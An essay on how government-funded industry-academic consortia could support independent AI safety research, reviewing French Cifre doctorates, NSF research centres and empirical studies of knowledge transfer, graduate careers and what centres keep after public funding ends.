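# What government-funded industry-academic consortia can contribute to AI safety research

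## What are these consortia, and why consider them for AI safety?

A government-funded industry-academic consortium is a standing arrangement in which a government, companies and universities jointly pay for, steer or carry out research. Most serve economic ends by turning university knowledge into products and supplying firms with trained researchers, chiefly in engineering, computing and the natural sciences. Denmark began supporting doctorates inside companies in 1970, according to *Industrial doctorates* (2024), a review of 54 papers, and France set up its own scheme in 1981. A consortium for research on the safety of advanced AI would be organized in the same way but for a rather different purpose, since it would examine the products of companies that help pay for it.

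The reason to consider these consortia is that they could give people outside AI companies the access they need to judge whether the companies' systems are safe, much as regulators and independent scientists judge drugs. Most of what these outsiders would need is held by a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey, which found that industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. It also reports that in 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, while Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Neither figure measures today's gap exactly, because the first counts models rather than computers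 or staff and the second is five years old. Chesterman and Loy expect private firms to remain dominant as data centres grow.

Money would close only part of this gap. A university team can usually query a finished model, as any customer can, but it normally cannot see the training data, unreleased versions or logs of how people use the model, and it cannot repeat a training run at the developer's scale. Even companies that release a model's code and internal parameters often withhold the training data or the tools they used to evaluate it, as Chesterman and Loy point out, and researchers at poorer universities depend on free services that a company may restrict or withdraw at any time. Most of the specialists who know why a system turned out as it did work for the company that built it.

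### What the research is, and what could go wrong with it

AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, methods of training and monitoring, and studies of what happens once people use a system. Some of this work overlaps with ordinary product development, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Companies do some of it unprompted, so a government that subsidises it may be paying for research that would have happened anyway. Companies are less interested in other parts. Strauss and colleagues (2025, cited in Chesterman and Loy) found that corporate research leans towards training and pre-release testing and is less likely to support work on problems that appear in use, such as bias.

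Researchers are independent when they can choose their questions and methods and publish the results without a sponsor's consent. Research is captured when it is steered towards a sponsor's interests, whether by pressure or by what gets funded and who gets access. A sponsor can bias a field without interfering with any scientist's work, by funding honest researchers whose methods tend to give results it likes. This bias is known as industrial selection. In AI, access can have the same effect as money. A developer that opens an unreleased model to some groups and refuses others will influence what the literature contains, even if it pays nobody.

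Here, credible research means research that outsiders can check and that parties with conflicting interests accept. A regulator or rival may have little reason to believe a company's internal study, even if it is correct. Independent researchers can also get a system wrong if they have too little access to it. Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging research and keeping it open to checking. They say universities' authority rests on making knowledge "credible, contestable, and independent of concentrated power". That seems sensible, but for AI safety it works only if companies give university researchers access to their systems. A consortium is one way to arrange this. The company provides access and some money, and gets recruits, cheaper research and perhaps a better reputation. The government pays part of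 the cost, and the university contributes staff and a tradition of open criticism.

### Five forms of consortium

Power is distributed very differently across the arrangements called "consortia". The table shows the usual pattern for five types, though individual contracts depart from it.

| Form | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Who employs the researchers | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
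| Membership centre | Members' fees pay for research; the state pays for administration | Members, by vote | Universities | Usually the university, with licences for members |
| Collaborative project grant | The state, with company cash, staff or equipment | Applicants propose; a state agency selects | Each partner employs its own | Whatever the partners' contract lays down, often joint ownership |
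| Pooled fund | Several sponsors, through one pot | The fund's own panel | The institutions that win grants | Usually those institutions, on the fund's terms |
| Jointly funded independent institute | Government and industry | The institute's board and scientific committees | The institute, or universities it pays | The institute or those universities |
| Industrial doctorate | The company, with a state subsidy | Company and university together; a state-appointed body vets | The company | Whatever the contract lays down, often joint ownership |

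In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, supports membership centres called Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers. Under NSF's *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* (2020), companies and government agencies pay yearly fees to a centre at one or more universities, and at least 90 per cent of the fees must go to the direct costs of research. NSF pays $150,000 a year per university site to run the centre for the first five years, then $100,000 or $150,000 a year for the next five, depending on how many members the centre attracts. After that, the centre has to support itself. A centre at a single university needs at least eight full members and $400,000 in fees, so its members contribute more than twice as much as NSF from the start. University staff and students carry out the projects. The research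 is supposed to be "pre-competitive", meaning that rival firms can share it and the researchers can publish it.

Members choose the projects through an advisory board, which formally only makes recommendations. A full fee buys one vote and half a fee buys half a vote, but no organisation can have more than two votes. NSF also forbids any voting method that would let one member fund its favourite project on its own, and it gives no vote to a company that one of the centre's researchers founded. In NSF's worked example, eleven organisations share 9.5 votes. Private companies hold 7.5, a non-profit holds one and a government agency holds one. One company pays $150,000 and another pays $100,000, but each gets two votes.

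These rules protect members from each other better than they protect the research from an interest that the members share. Suppose three frontier developers joined a single-university centre with the minimum eight members, and each bought two memberships while the other five members bought one each. The three developers would have six of the eleven votes. This is unlikely in a field with dozens of mid-sized firms, but easy to imagine in frontier AI.

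NSF's older *Sample agreement form* gives patents to the university and a royalty-free, non-exclusive licence to any member that helps pay for patenting. Brock and Lou (2022), in *Background IP in University Hosted Industry Consortia*, describe similar licence terms at ATOMIC, an NSF centre where every member must sign an identical agreement. Software matters more than patents for most AI safety work, and NSF's *IUCRC Membership Agreement* includes a clause that releases all software the centre writes as open source, with no patents. An alternative clause puts the centre's results in the public domain once members have reviewed the publication. Either clause would suit a safety test that anyone should be able to run. When NSF last updated its *IUCRC solicitation* page, the programme was active but closed to proposals for new centres, with a new call expected later in 2026 if funds allowed.

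A collaborative project grant is narrower. A university and one or more companies propose a defined piece of research, a public agency selects it, and the arrangement ends with the project. The contract between the partners sets much of the detail, and France's ministry of higher education and research (MESR) offers templates for it. In MESR's *Modèle CONTRAT DE COLLABORATION DE RECHERCHE* (2026), the company pays the university a fixed sum, which it cannot reduce if the results disappoint. The partners own the results equally and may use them freely in their own further research, while the company pays for exclusive commercial rights in an agreed field. In MESR's alternative *Modèle CONTRAT DE COLLABORATION DE RECHERCHE* (2026), the university sells its share of the results to the company.

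In a pooled fund, sponsors combine their money, and a panel that no single sponsor controls awards it. Sponsors can't pick their own grantees, which removes the most direct route to capture. The fund's independence then depends largely on who appoints the panel and whether a large sponsor can threaten to leave. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads with money from governments, companies and charities, is the nearest example in AI safety. Such a fund can provide money and perhaps computing time, but a grantee who wants to study an unreleased model still needs the developer's permission.

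A jointly funded independent institute has its own board, staff and reputation. One example is the Health Effects Institute in the United States, which studies air pollution with money from government and vehicle makers. In a joint laboratory, by contrast, a company and a university manage the research together. MESR's *Amplifier la recherche partenariale public-privé* (2025) proposes matching every private euro in French joint laboratories with a public one, with the stated aims of keeping the scheme simple and attracting more private research money. A similar matching rule could also fund an institute that is independent of its sponsors.

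### How a Cifre doctorate works

An industrial doctorate is a PhD that a student does partly as a company's employee and partly in a university, usually with a state subsidy. France's version is called Cifre (*Conventions industrielles de formation par la recherche*). Université PSL's *Webinaire sur les dispositifs CIFRE et COFRA* (2026) reports 1,857 awards in 2024 and a target of 2,150 a year by 2027. Small and medium-sized firms host 45 per cent of the students and large companies 38 per cent. *Évaluation des effets du dispositif Cifre sur les entreprises et les doctorants* (Guillouzouic and Malgouyres, 2020) found that engineering and computing were the most common disciplines between 2008 and 2018, and that the graduates it studied had steadier jobs but fewer academic publications.

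Each project involves a student, a company and a university laboratory. The company and the laboratory first agree on a topic, which must fit the company's research aims. The company then applies to the ANRT, the national research association that runs the scheme for the ministry. An academic assesses the science and the laboratory, and a regional official assesses the company's finances and its ability to supervise a researcher. A committee that meets monthly makes the decision. The state can therefore reject a poor project, but it does not choose the research questions.

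The ANRT then signs a contract promising the company 14,000 euros a year for three years. A second contract, between the company and the laboratory, sets out how the student's time is divided, what the company pays the laboratory, who owns the results, and the rules on secrecy and publication. The student works full-time on the thesis. An even split between the two sites is common, but Université PSL reports that some students spend 60 or 70 per cent of their time at the company. USPN's *Lettre de cadrage du dispositif CIFRE/COFRA* (2026) explains that since January 2026 the file must include both the second contract and the student's employment contract. Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026* adds that the company and the laboratory must sign their contract before the thesis starts. This should help students, who can find out what they will be allowed to publish before they commit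 three years to a topic.

The subsidy has been 14,000 euros a year since 2013. Minimum pay rose from 23,484 euros in 2018 to 27,600 in 2026, so the subsidy has fallen from about 60 per cent of the minimum salary to about half. The company can also claim a research tax credit. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres calculate that in 2018 a student on minimum pay cost the employer 32,878 euros a year, including social charges. The credit was 30 per cent of the amount left after subtracting the subsidy from one and a half times that cost, or 10,595 euros. After the subsidy and credit, the company paid 8,283 euros, about a quarter of the cost. The company also pays the laboratory. The École normale supérieure, a member of the PSL group, asks for at least 45,000 euros over three years.

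Under the Cifre clauses in MESR's template contract, the company and the university define the topic jointly, with advice from the thesis supervisor. Each needs the other's written consent to publish results while the contract runs and for six months afterwards, although silence for two months counts as consent. This is a form of pre-publication review, a contractual right to read, delay or cut a paper before it appears. The partner may remove details that would harm commercial use, as long as the paper keeps its scientific value, and may delay publication by up to 18 months to protect a patentable result. It cannot stop the student from defending the thesis, but the defence may be closed to the public. The parties can negotiate, so individual contracts may differ from the template.

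Of the five forms, an arrangement like Cifre would probably give an AI safety researcher the closest view of a developer's systems. It would also make the researcher most dependent on the developer for salary, data and perhaps the next job. *Industrial doctorates* reports fears among scholars that such programmes compromise universities' autonomy and students' freedom. The evidence on either side is thin, as 36 of the 54 papers in the review are qualitative, and most of them deal with Europe.

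### What a consortium has to beat

A government could also leave safety research to the developers, pay for all of it itself, or rely on charitable foundations. Developers' in-house researchers have the best access and the shortest path from a finding to a change in the product. But managers decide what they study and release, and Chesterman and Loy see evidence of commercial pressure to scale back work that might slow the launch of more powerful models.

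Purely public research, in state institutes or in universities on state grants, avoids company money. Governments have also begun to supply the computers, through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot in the United States and the Isambard-AI facility in Britain. Computers alone do not give researchers access to a developer's systems, but if a law gave state inspectors the right to examine frontier models, much of the case for a consortium would disappear. Public funding can also bring political pressure. Chesterman and Loy point to recent American experience, in which research funding was used to enforce ideological compliance on universities.

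Philanthropic foundations can move quickly and fund research on questions that ministers and shareholders would rather avoid. But they have no legal power to demand access, their boards can change priorities at any time, and their money may come from fortunes made in technology.

A consortium is worth the considerable administrative work only if it gives researchers access they could not get with public or charitable money alone, and produces results that people would not believe if they came only from the developer. It might do neither. The worst outcome would be giving up independence for access that the developer would have granted anyway.

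The comparison uses four tests. The first is knowledge transfer, meaning whether outsiders learn things about frontier systems that they could not otherwise have learned, and whether developers change anything in response. The second is freedom to publish, especially findings that embarrass a sponsor. The third is independence in choosing questions and methods, which a sponsor can influence long before there is a paper to review. The fourth is lasting results, meaning the trained people, shared tools and working institutions that remain after the subsidy ends. Self-selection makes lasting results hard to measure. The people and firms that join a scheme differ from those that do not, so a simple comparison between the two groups will tend to make the scheme look better or worse than it is.

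## How much knowledge passes between companies and universities?

Joint research seems to pass knowledge in both directions. In the best available studies, academics who worked with companies wrote more papers with them or published more work that built on a shared discovery, and firms that worked with universities sold more new products. The effects are moderate, though, and none of these studies deals with AI safety. Researchers can't observe knowledge transfer directly, so they count indirect signs of it, such as papers with authors from both sides or sales of new products. It is much harder to show that the collaboration caused these outcomes.

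### Why a plain comparison misleads

The main obstacle to measuring knowledge transfer is self-selection, and German survey data show how large it can be. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Rammer (2024), in *Industry-Science-Interaction in Innovation*, compared firms that did joint research with universities and firms that did not. Between 2013 and 2015, before the years in which they looked for effects, the collaborating firms averaged 947 employees and €25.6 million a year in sales of new products, while the others averaged 222 employees and €12.6 million. Later differences between the groups might therefore reflect this existing lead rather than the research with universities.

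Academics also choose whether to collaborate, which can bias comparisons in either direction. Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, point out that companies look for able partners, who would have published a lot anyway, and this makes collaboration look better than it is. But the most able researchers can also turn most companies down, while weaker ones take whatever money they can get, and this makes heavy collaboration look worse than it is. If academics also take their more applied problems to companies, and applied problems yield fewer papers whoever works on them, a simple comparison will wrongly attribute the lower output to working with companies.

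Assigning research partners by lottery would solve the problem, but governments rarely do this. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which an accident unrelated to the quality of the people or projects decides who collaborates. Statistical adjustment, such as comparing firms of the same size and industry or the same person before and after a grant, is weaker because it can't reliably remove differences that nobody recorded.

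### Eurostars and the accident of national budgets

*The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens, 2026) is the study that comes closest to a lottery. It examined the first phase of Eurostars, a European programme that subsidises research by small firms. In that phase, from 2008 to 2013, 33 countries and the European Commission put up an estimated €500 million. A firm with fewer than 250 employees had to lead each project, with at least one other small firm from another country. Universities, research institutes and larger companies could join, and about half of the applications included an academic partner. The work had to be civilian and close to the market. In one project, firms from Germany and Hungary and universities in Mainz and Paris used genetic material from marine sponges to make industrial enzymes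 more resilient.

At least two independent experts assessed each application, which received a score between 0 and 600. Each country paid only for its own participants, because the governments did not want to subsidise each other's researchers. If any country in a project had run out of money, the whole project got nothing, however good its score. With a single budget, the programme would have funded projects in order of score until the money ran out.

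In a hypothetical example, every participant needs €200,000. Country A has €600,000, enough for three participants, and country B has €800,000, enough for four.

| Invented project | Score | Participants from A | Participants from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 500 | 2, including a university | 1 | Funded |
| Green | 490 | 2, including a university | 1 | Not funded |
| Blue | 480 | 1 | 2, including a university | Funded |

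Red uses two of country A's three grants. Green needs two from A, which has only one left, so Green gets nothing even though B could still pay its share. Blue needs one grant from A and two from B, and both countries can afford that. The scientist in country B wins a grant for a slightly weaker project, while the scientist in country A goes without. If the countries had shared one budget, Green would have won instead of Blue.

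In the real programme, such gaps also arose within a single country. Applicants could hardly have exploited the rule, because they did not know how each country's budget compared with demand. Hünermund and colleagues studied only projects that scored between 400 and 520, the range in which some won funding and others did not. This left 682 lead academic researchers, of whom 51.3% won funding, with an average grant of €192,000. Funded and unfunded researchers with similar scores had similar careers, publications, citations and patents when they applied, and their output had moved in parallel over the previous five years. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the difference in funding to budgets rather than merit.

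After winning a grant, researchers published 25% more papers with company co-authors, though the standard errors imply a range of about 3% to 52%. Their total output rose by 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change (the range runs from a 7% fall to a 13% rise). Patents and papers in leading journals did not change measurably either.

The 25% increase is also small in absolute terms. The average researcher in the sample published 4.3 papers a year, only 0.4 of them with a company, so a 25% rise means about one extra joint paper every ten years. An alternative estimate in the same study makes it one every six or seven years. The programme's purpose was to develop new products, but if it had been to produce joint papers, this would be a poor return on €192,000.

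Critics of such schemes worry that they pull academics away from their own questions. Hünermund and colleagues checked whether researchers' papers carried new keywords, appeared in new journals, or had abstracts that differed from those of the previous three years. They found no shift on any measure. This is only partly reassuring, because Eurostars mostly attracts people whose work is already close to application and who had little need to change direction. A researcher can also keep the same topic and keywords while dropping the questions a partner dislikes.

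The collaboration also lasted. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers who had won a grant published 37% more papers with companies than those who had not, although the margin of error is again wide. This later difference is more interesting than the initial rise, which was partly automatic because people paid to do a project with a company tend to write it up with the company. Those write-ups can't explain joint papers published up to a decade after the programme ended.

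It is less clear what passed between the partners. Hünermund and colleagues conclude that knowledge flowed from industry to academia, mostly by ruling out other explanations. Researchers did not gain more co-authors, and the grants could not pay for expensive equipment, so the joint papers probably did not come from bigger teams or better laboratories. However, counting co-authors would have missed assistants who were never listed as authors. The lack of new co-authors also suggests that the grants mainly deepened existing relationships.

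Some groups seem to have gained more than others. Joint papers rose by 40% in information and communication technology, while the rise in other fields was not statistically significant. Researchers with less than 12 years' experience raised their total output by 24% but did not publish more with companies. More experienced researchers published 38% more joint papers, but their total output did not change. Hünermund and colleagues suggest that younger researchers may have used the money to build an academic reputation. Joint papers also rose by 52% among less-cited researchers and by 50% at public research institutes, with no clear rise at universities. Hünermund and colleagues rightly treat all these splits as only suggestive. The gap between computing and other fields, for instance, is smaller than its standard error.

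### The same discovery, with and without a company

Occasionally, two teams make the same discovery at about the same time and only one of them has a company partner. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, found 33 such cases from 1996 to 2008, mostly in the life sciences, by searching for papers that later authors regularly cite together. In September 2003, for example, *Cell* published two papers on how HIV gets out of an infected cell. A Harvard team wrote one, and scientists at the University of Utah and Heidelberg University wrote the other with Myriad Pharmaceuticals.

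Once both teams have published, they face the same scientific and commercial opportunities, so a more promising problem can't explain why one team does more with the discovery. Bikard and colleagues counted the later papers in which each team's main academic author cited the discovery. Academics with a company partner published 37% more of these papers, or nearly eight extra on an average of 21, and the gap grew to 50% when the count gave more weight to highly cited papers. They did not neglect their other research to do this. Before the discovery, they had published slightly less than their rivals, so companies had not simply picked the most productive scientists.

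Bikard and colleagues attribute the result to a division of labour. The company handles patents and product development, which frees the academics to follow up the science. It may also have materials or techniques that a university lacks. One academic told them that a partner's rapid screening had sped up the team's work. A scientist at a large drug company said the company sent mice to academic laboratories for experiments because it could not do all the science itself. Funding alone made no difference. In a larger set of 540 simultaneous discoveries, academics with industry grants published no more follow-up work than those without.

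If this explanation is right, academics with company partners should also patent less. In the main analysis they patented far less, but only 22% of the academics had any follow-up patent, and the difference was not statistically significant in simpler models.

The gain in papers also depended on the discovery and the company. For discoveries that many later patents cited, academics with a company partner published 54% more papers. For other discoveries, the estimate was negative but not statistically significant. Academics whose partners were more than ten years old, such as Merck and Novartis, published 67% more, while those who partnered with start-ups saw no gain.

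This is clever evidence, but there isn't much of it. In a head-to-head count, the academic with the company partner published more in about 59% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The 37% comes from a model that also adjusts for experience, team size and other differences. The design accounts for the choice of problem but not the choice of partner, because nobody assigned companies to teams at random. The discoveries were also exceptional, with even the least-cited paper in the top 1% of its field. The collaborations were not necessarily part of any government scheme.

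### When collaboration becomes too much

By contrast, Toole and Czarnitzki (2010), cited by Bikard and colleagues, found that American life scientists published 19% less per year after they became involved in companies through a federal small-business programme. The findings could both be right if industry work helps an academic up to a certain amount and hurts beyond it.

Banal-Estañol and colleagues tested this idea using data on 3,991 engineering academics at 40 British universities from 1986 to 2007. Britain's main public funder of engineering research, the EPSRC, encourages applicants to bring in company partners but does not require it. For each academic, the researchers calculated the share of EPSRC funding over the previous five years that came from grants with a company partner. Publications rose with this share until it reached about 31%, then fell.

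In the estimated equation, the logarithm of one plus the number of papers changes by 0.925*s* − 1.710*s*², where *s* is the natural logarithm of one plus the share of a lecturer's EPSRC grants that involve a company. The change is greatest when *s* is 0.925 ÷ (2 × 1.710), or 0.27, which corresponds to a share of 31%. For a lecturer with EPSRC money and no patents, the equation gives 0.95 papers a year if none of the grants involves a company, 1.21 at the peak, and 0.63 if all of them do. A lecturer with no EPSRC money would publish 0.60. Above a share of about 72%, a lecturer publishes less than one with the same kind of grant and no company partners.

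Banal-Estañol and colleagues think a moderate amount of industry work brings in new ideas and money, but that beyond this amount, the extra ideas are worth less and meetings, consulting and commercial tasks take time away from research. Companies may also want work on problems of little scientific interest, or restrict what their partners publish.

To deal with self-selection, they used the number of manufacturing firms near the university and the share of the department's research money that came from industry. Both should affect an academic's chances of finding a company partner without directly affecting how much the academic publishes. Without this correction, the curve was flatter, and academics who worked almost entirely with industry looked more productive than they should have. But a department with plenty of industry money may also have better equipment or lighter teaching, either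 of which could affect publications, so this is a less convincing experiment than the Eurostars budgets.

The shape of the curve is more reliable than the 31% figure, because the peak moved to 17% when the study counted two years of grants instead of five. The peak also appeared only for papers in applied journals, which made up 74% of the total, and not for basic science. Still, such a curve would fit the Eurostars result, where researchers funded mainly by conventional grants added one moderate industry project and their total output did not fall.

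### What companies get out of it

Carioli and colleagues studied knowledge moving the other way, from universities into products. They used 2,907 yearly observations from 2013 to 2020 of German firms that did research and had recently introduced a new product. The survey distinguished joint research from contract research, licensing, and exchanges of staff or students. To reduce bias from self-selection, they gave most weight to firms that resembled the collaborators in size, research spending, industry and past partnerships, then tracked changes in each firm's sales.

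Joint research raised sales of new products by about 29%, or about €366,000 a year for a typical firm. Contract research, licensing and exchanges had no significant effect. Joint research may work better because both sides can change direction as they learn, and because people who work together pick up knowledge that is hard to write down. However, a test could not rule out that all four arrangements had the same effect, so these results are weak evidence against the other three. They also do not settle whether firms benefit from hosting doctoral students, which other studies have examined directly.

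Carioli and colleagues also report that joint research raised sales only when the government subsidised it, but their estimates are less clear-cut. With a subsidy, sales of new products rose by about 36%. Without one, they rose by about 19%, but only a fifth of the observations of joint research were unsubsidised, so this figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The main analysis does not test whether the two effects differ from each other. About 61% of firms with subsidies called their joint research highly effective, against 29% of those without. But public agencies try to pick good projects, and good projects would probably have done better anyway. The data therefore show that subsidised joint research tends to benefit firms, but not that the subsidy is the reason.

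### How far this carries over to AI

The biggest difference between Eurostars and an AI safety consortium is what the company wants from the research. Most Eurostars firms were small (only 17% of those in the sample teamed up with a larger one), and they wanted academics to help them make a product, so they gained when their academic partners succeeded. A frontier developer is a large company whose own product the consortium would study, and it may lose, at least for a while, if its academic partner shows that a model is dangerous. The Eurostars results don't show how freely a company shares what it knows in that position. A grant of €192,000 matters a good deal to a small firm, but it would not persuade a developer to open up its systems.

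The drug companies in the simultaneous-discovery study are a closer match in size. An unreleased model could serve much the same purpose as the mice, because only the company has it and outsiders know how to examine it. But academics in that study gained from a company partner only when the discovery had commercial promise. Safety research that overlaps with product development has commercial promise. A test that mainly gives a developer reasons to delay a release has much less, so these results give little reason to expect similar gains from that kind of work.

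The finding closest to AI is the 40% rise in joint papers in information technology. Hünermund and colleagues suggest that academics gained more there because computing had weaker links between universities and industry than biology or engineering did. It is unclear whether this still applies to AI, where companies now build most of the notable models. The British curve is probably more useful as a warning. The 31% figure should not be applied to AI, but a researcher who needs a developer's permission for every project would be at the far end of any such curve. Academics in a consortium would be safer spending part of their time on models that anyone can download and study.

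Repeating these studies in AI would not show whether anyone adopted safety knowledge, which matters most, because the studies measure papers and sales. If a university team found a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixed it within a week, the consortium would have achieved what it should, but there might be no joint paper or extra sales. Ten joint papers on a monitoring method would look like a success even if the developer never used it. A better evaluation would track whether each finding led the developer to change its training, tests or release plans.

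A government could also deliberately set up the kind of comparison that Eurostars produced by accident. If more good teams applied for access to a model than the consortium could take, it could choose randomly among those with similar scores and track both the teams it accepted and those it turned down. The agreement would have to require this from the start, and also require developers to report what they did with each finding.

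## What remains years later, for the graduates and for the centres?

Most graduates of industrial doctorates work in companies, with good pay and steady jobs, and few become academics. Research centres can outlive their government funding, but they tend to keep what their remaining sponsors value, and basic research is among the activities most at risk. The evidence on graduates comes from France and Denmark, and the evidence on centres comes from American engineering and chipmaking. Almost none of it concerns AI, but it helps to predict whether any safety consortium would add to the people who can judge frontier systems from outside or mainly train staff for the developers.

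### French engineers three years after the thesis

Guillouzouic and Malgouyres's 2020 evaluation of Cifre for the Institut des politiques publiques, a research institute in Paris, used a national survey that asked people who left education in 2010 and 2013 about their work three years later. The evaluation covered only people with both an engineering diploma and a doctorate. In France the diploma helps people find jobs whatever thesis they write, so comparing all doctoral graduates would mislead. Of the people it covered, 157 had done a Cifre and 542 had not. The two groups were about the same age, and their school results and parents' occupations did not differ significantly.

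| Engineers with a doctorate | Cifre | Other doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Had a permanent job after three years | 55% | 41% |
| Average monthly pay after three years | €2,647 | €2,454 |
| Worked in the private sector | 71% | 56% |
| Wanted a public research post when they finished | 17% | 40% |
| Published in a refereed journal before finishing | 66% | 80% |
| Qualified for university lectureships | 11% | 34% |

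After adjusting for other differences, Guillouzouic and Malgouyres conclude that a Cifre raises the chance of a permanent job by about 17 percentage points and pay by about 7%. Their fullest set of adjustments gives 18 points and 6%. The sample is small, so the margins of error are wide, roughly 6 to 30 points for jobs and 0 to 12% for pay.

The effect on jobs is partly due to the many graduates who stay with the company that hosted them. French labour law makes it almost compulsory to offer a permanent contract to someone who has spent three years there on a temporary one. In a 2016 survey by the ANRT, 27% of Cifre graduates still worked for their host a year after the thesis. People who want a university career often spend years in temporary research posts, so they can look unsuccessful after three years when they are only following a slower path. To check whether this affected their estimates,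 Guillouzouic and Malgouyres looked only at graduates who wanted to work in the private sector, and the estimates hardly changed.

They also tested whether differences that the survey did not record could explain the results. Their method, which the economist Emily Oster developed, assumes that unrecorded differences between the groups matter as much as the recorded ones. The result depends on how much of the variation in people's jobs or pay all these differences together could explain. If they could explain half of it, the effect on permanent jobs would be 17.7 points, and if they could explain all of it, 15.2 points. The effect on pay is much less secure. It falls below 2% under the first assumption and becomes a loss of more than 10% under the second, which Guillouzouic and Malgouyres consider particularly unfavourable. They also compared only people who matched on every recorded characteristic.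 This left 102 people and an effect on jobs close to zero, but the margin of error is so large that this is only weak evidence against the main result.

Cifre graduates did less well on academic measures. With the same adjustments, they were 16 percentage points less likely to have published in a refereed journal before finishing. A lack of academic ambition cannot fully explain this, because the gap was 19 points among people who all wanted private-sector careers. Cifre graduates were also much less likely to obtain the national qualification that the survey's graduates needed for a university lectureship. Ambition explains more of this difference, since only 15% of Cifre graduates applied, against 37% of the others. Among applicants, 78% of Cifre graduates and 91% of the others succeeded, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real. A Cifre therefore does not clearly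 rule out an academic career, but few of its graduates pursue one.

Guillouzouic and Malgouyres suggest that Cifre theses may benefit outsiders less than ordinary theses do, because fewer of their results reach journals. That loss may be acceptable when the aim is to improve a manufacturing process, but it would be more serious in safety research, where outsiders need to check the findings.

### Danish graduates in the registers

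Denmark keeps registers that link each person's education, employer and income, so researchers there do not have to rely on surveys. Oxford Research's *The Effect of the Industrial PhD Programme on Employment and Income* (2012) covers 676 people who had completed an industrial doctorate by 2010. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, matched them with an equal number of conventional PhD graduates of the same sex and field who had as much work experience before the doctorate.

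In 2010 the industrial graduates earned 636,158 kroner on average, about 6% more than the conventional ones. But this advantage disappears within each sector. In private companies, conventional graduates earned 700,582 kroner and industrial graduates 674,922. The industrial doctorate seems to raise pay by leading people into companies, which pay more than universities, rather than by making them more valuable there. This comparison is also imperfect, since the conventional graduates who move to companies may be those companies want most.

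Kuhn's earlier evaluation for the Danish government, *Analysis of the Industrial PhD Programme*, found a similar gap. He compared the hourly wages of 430 industrial graduates and about 5,850 conventional ones in 2006. The industrial graduates earned 9% more, or 6% more after he also adjusted for the subject of the doctorate and the age at which they received it. They earned about 7% more than similar university graduates without a doctorate. Kuhn did not compare people within the same sector, so his results are consistent with Oxford Research's explanation.

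The groups differ much more in where they work. Oxford Research found that 78% of industrial graduates had jobs in the private sector in 2010, against 48% of conventional graduates, and 10% did research and teaching in higher education, against 30%. Industrial graduates were also more likely to work as engineers (26% against 15%) and slightly more likely to be managers (8% against 5%). Around 99% of both groups had work, excluding people who were retired or on leave. The French gain in permanent employment may therefore be due in good part to the French labour market, and a government elsewhere shouldn't count on the same gain.

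These evaluations are unusually good for the field. In *Industrial doctorates*, Compagnucci and Spigarelli classed only five of the 54 papers they reviewed as purely quantitative and another six as partly so. They found no quantitative study that followed the same people over time. They cite a 2010 article in which Taran Thune judged the evidence on employment inconclusive because most studies had asked students about their ambitions instead of looking at their later careers. The review covered only articles and conference papers in English, so it left out government reports such as the French and Danish ones. Even with those reports, the evidence on careers is thin. The French survey stops after three years, and the main Danish comparisons look at a single point in time and mix recent graduates with people who had finished many years earlier.

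### What the host companies keep

A company that hosts a doctoral student might build a lasting research team or just use cheap labour for three years. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres studied firms with fewer than 100 employees that hosted their first Cifre student between 2009 and 2016. Hours worked by research engineers rose by about 35% when the student arrived, but the increase faded in the third year after arrival, around the end of the contract.

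Much of this rise is automatic, because the student normally counts as a research engineer. In a related sample of 402 host firms, the average firm had 2.5 such engineers in 2009, so one student would add 40%. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres compared those hosts with 8,399 firms that claimed the research tax credit but took no Cifre students. They found that the hosts employed more engineers of all kinds and that their value added rose, with the gain going to wages rather than profits. The evaluation does not attribute this growth to Cifre, because firms seem to take a student when they are already expanding their research.

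Kuhn's study of Danish companies is more favourable to the programme, but less convincing than it first appears. He matched each of 270 companies that had hosted one to three industrial doctorates with two similar companies that had hosted none. In the full sample, patent applications rose by about 70% relative to the controls. Among the 129 hosts with the closest matches, they rose from 0.07 to 0.18 per company per year, or one extra application every nine years, while the controls hardly changed.

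The closest matches also suggest that hosting a student raised annual employment growth by 3.4 people, but the hosts did not grow any faster than before. Kuhn's estimates imply that they added about 1.6 employees a year both before and after they took a student, while the controls went from adding almost three a year to losing about half a person. The difference is an effect of the programme only if the hosts would otherwise have slowed down just as sharply. The controls may instead have been chosen in an unusually good year, when they most resembled a growing host, and then fallen back. The same problem affects most of the estimated gain in gross profit. That gain was no longer statistically significant when Kuhn followed the firms for ten years instead of five. He found no clear effect on productivity.

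Neither evaluation provides much evidence about companies as large as the frontier developers. The French one excludes most large groups because they hosted students throughout the period, and Kuhn dropped companies with more than three projects, partly because he could not find similar firms to compare them with. Both evaluations also leave out university laboratories. Guillouzouic and Malgouyres had planned to study what the laboratories gained from Cifre but lacked the data.

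### When a centre's public money stops

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds its Engineering Research Centers, which combine university research and teaching with industrial partnerships, for ten or eleven years. A centre must then support itself or compete again with a substantially different plan. NSF calls this point graduation, and 33 centres had reached it by the time of *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*.

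A centre that survives the end of NSF funding may change greatly. According to the ERC Association's *Life After NSF*, successful centres have seen their funding fall by as much as 90% or rise as much as tenfold. Most planned to raise more money from a wider range of sources. The full range of outcomes must be worse, since these figures cover only the successful centres. The activities most at risk are those that NSF's money probably made possible, including basic research, support for undergraduates, and the centre's own staff and infrastructure. Graduate education can also suffer. These activities survive only if the lead university values them enough to pay for them.

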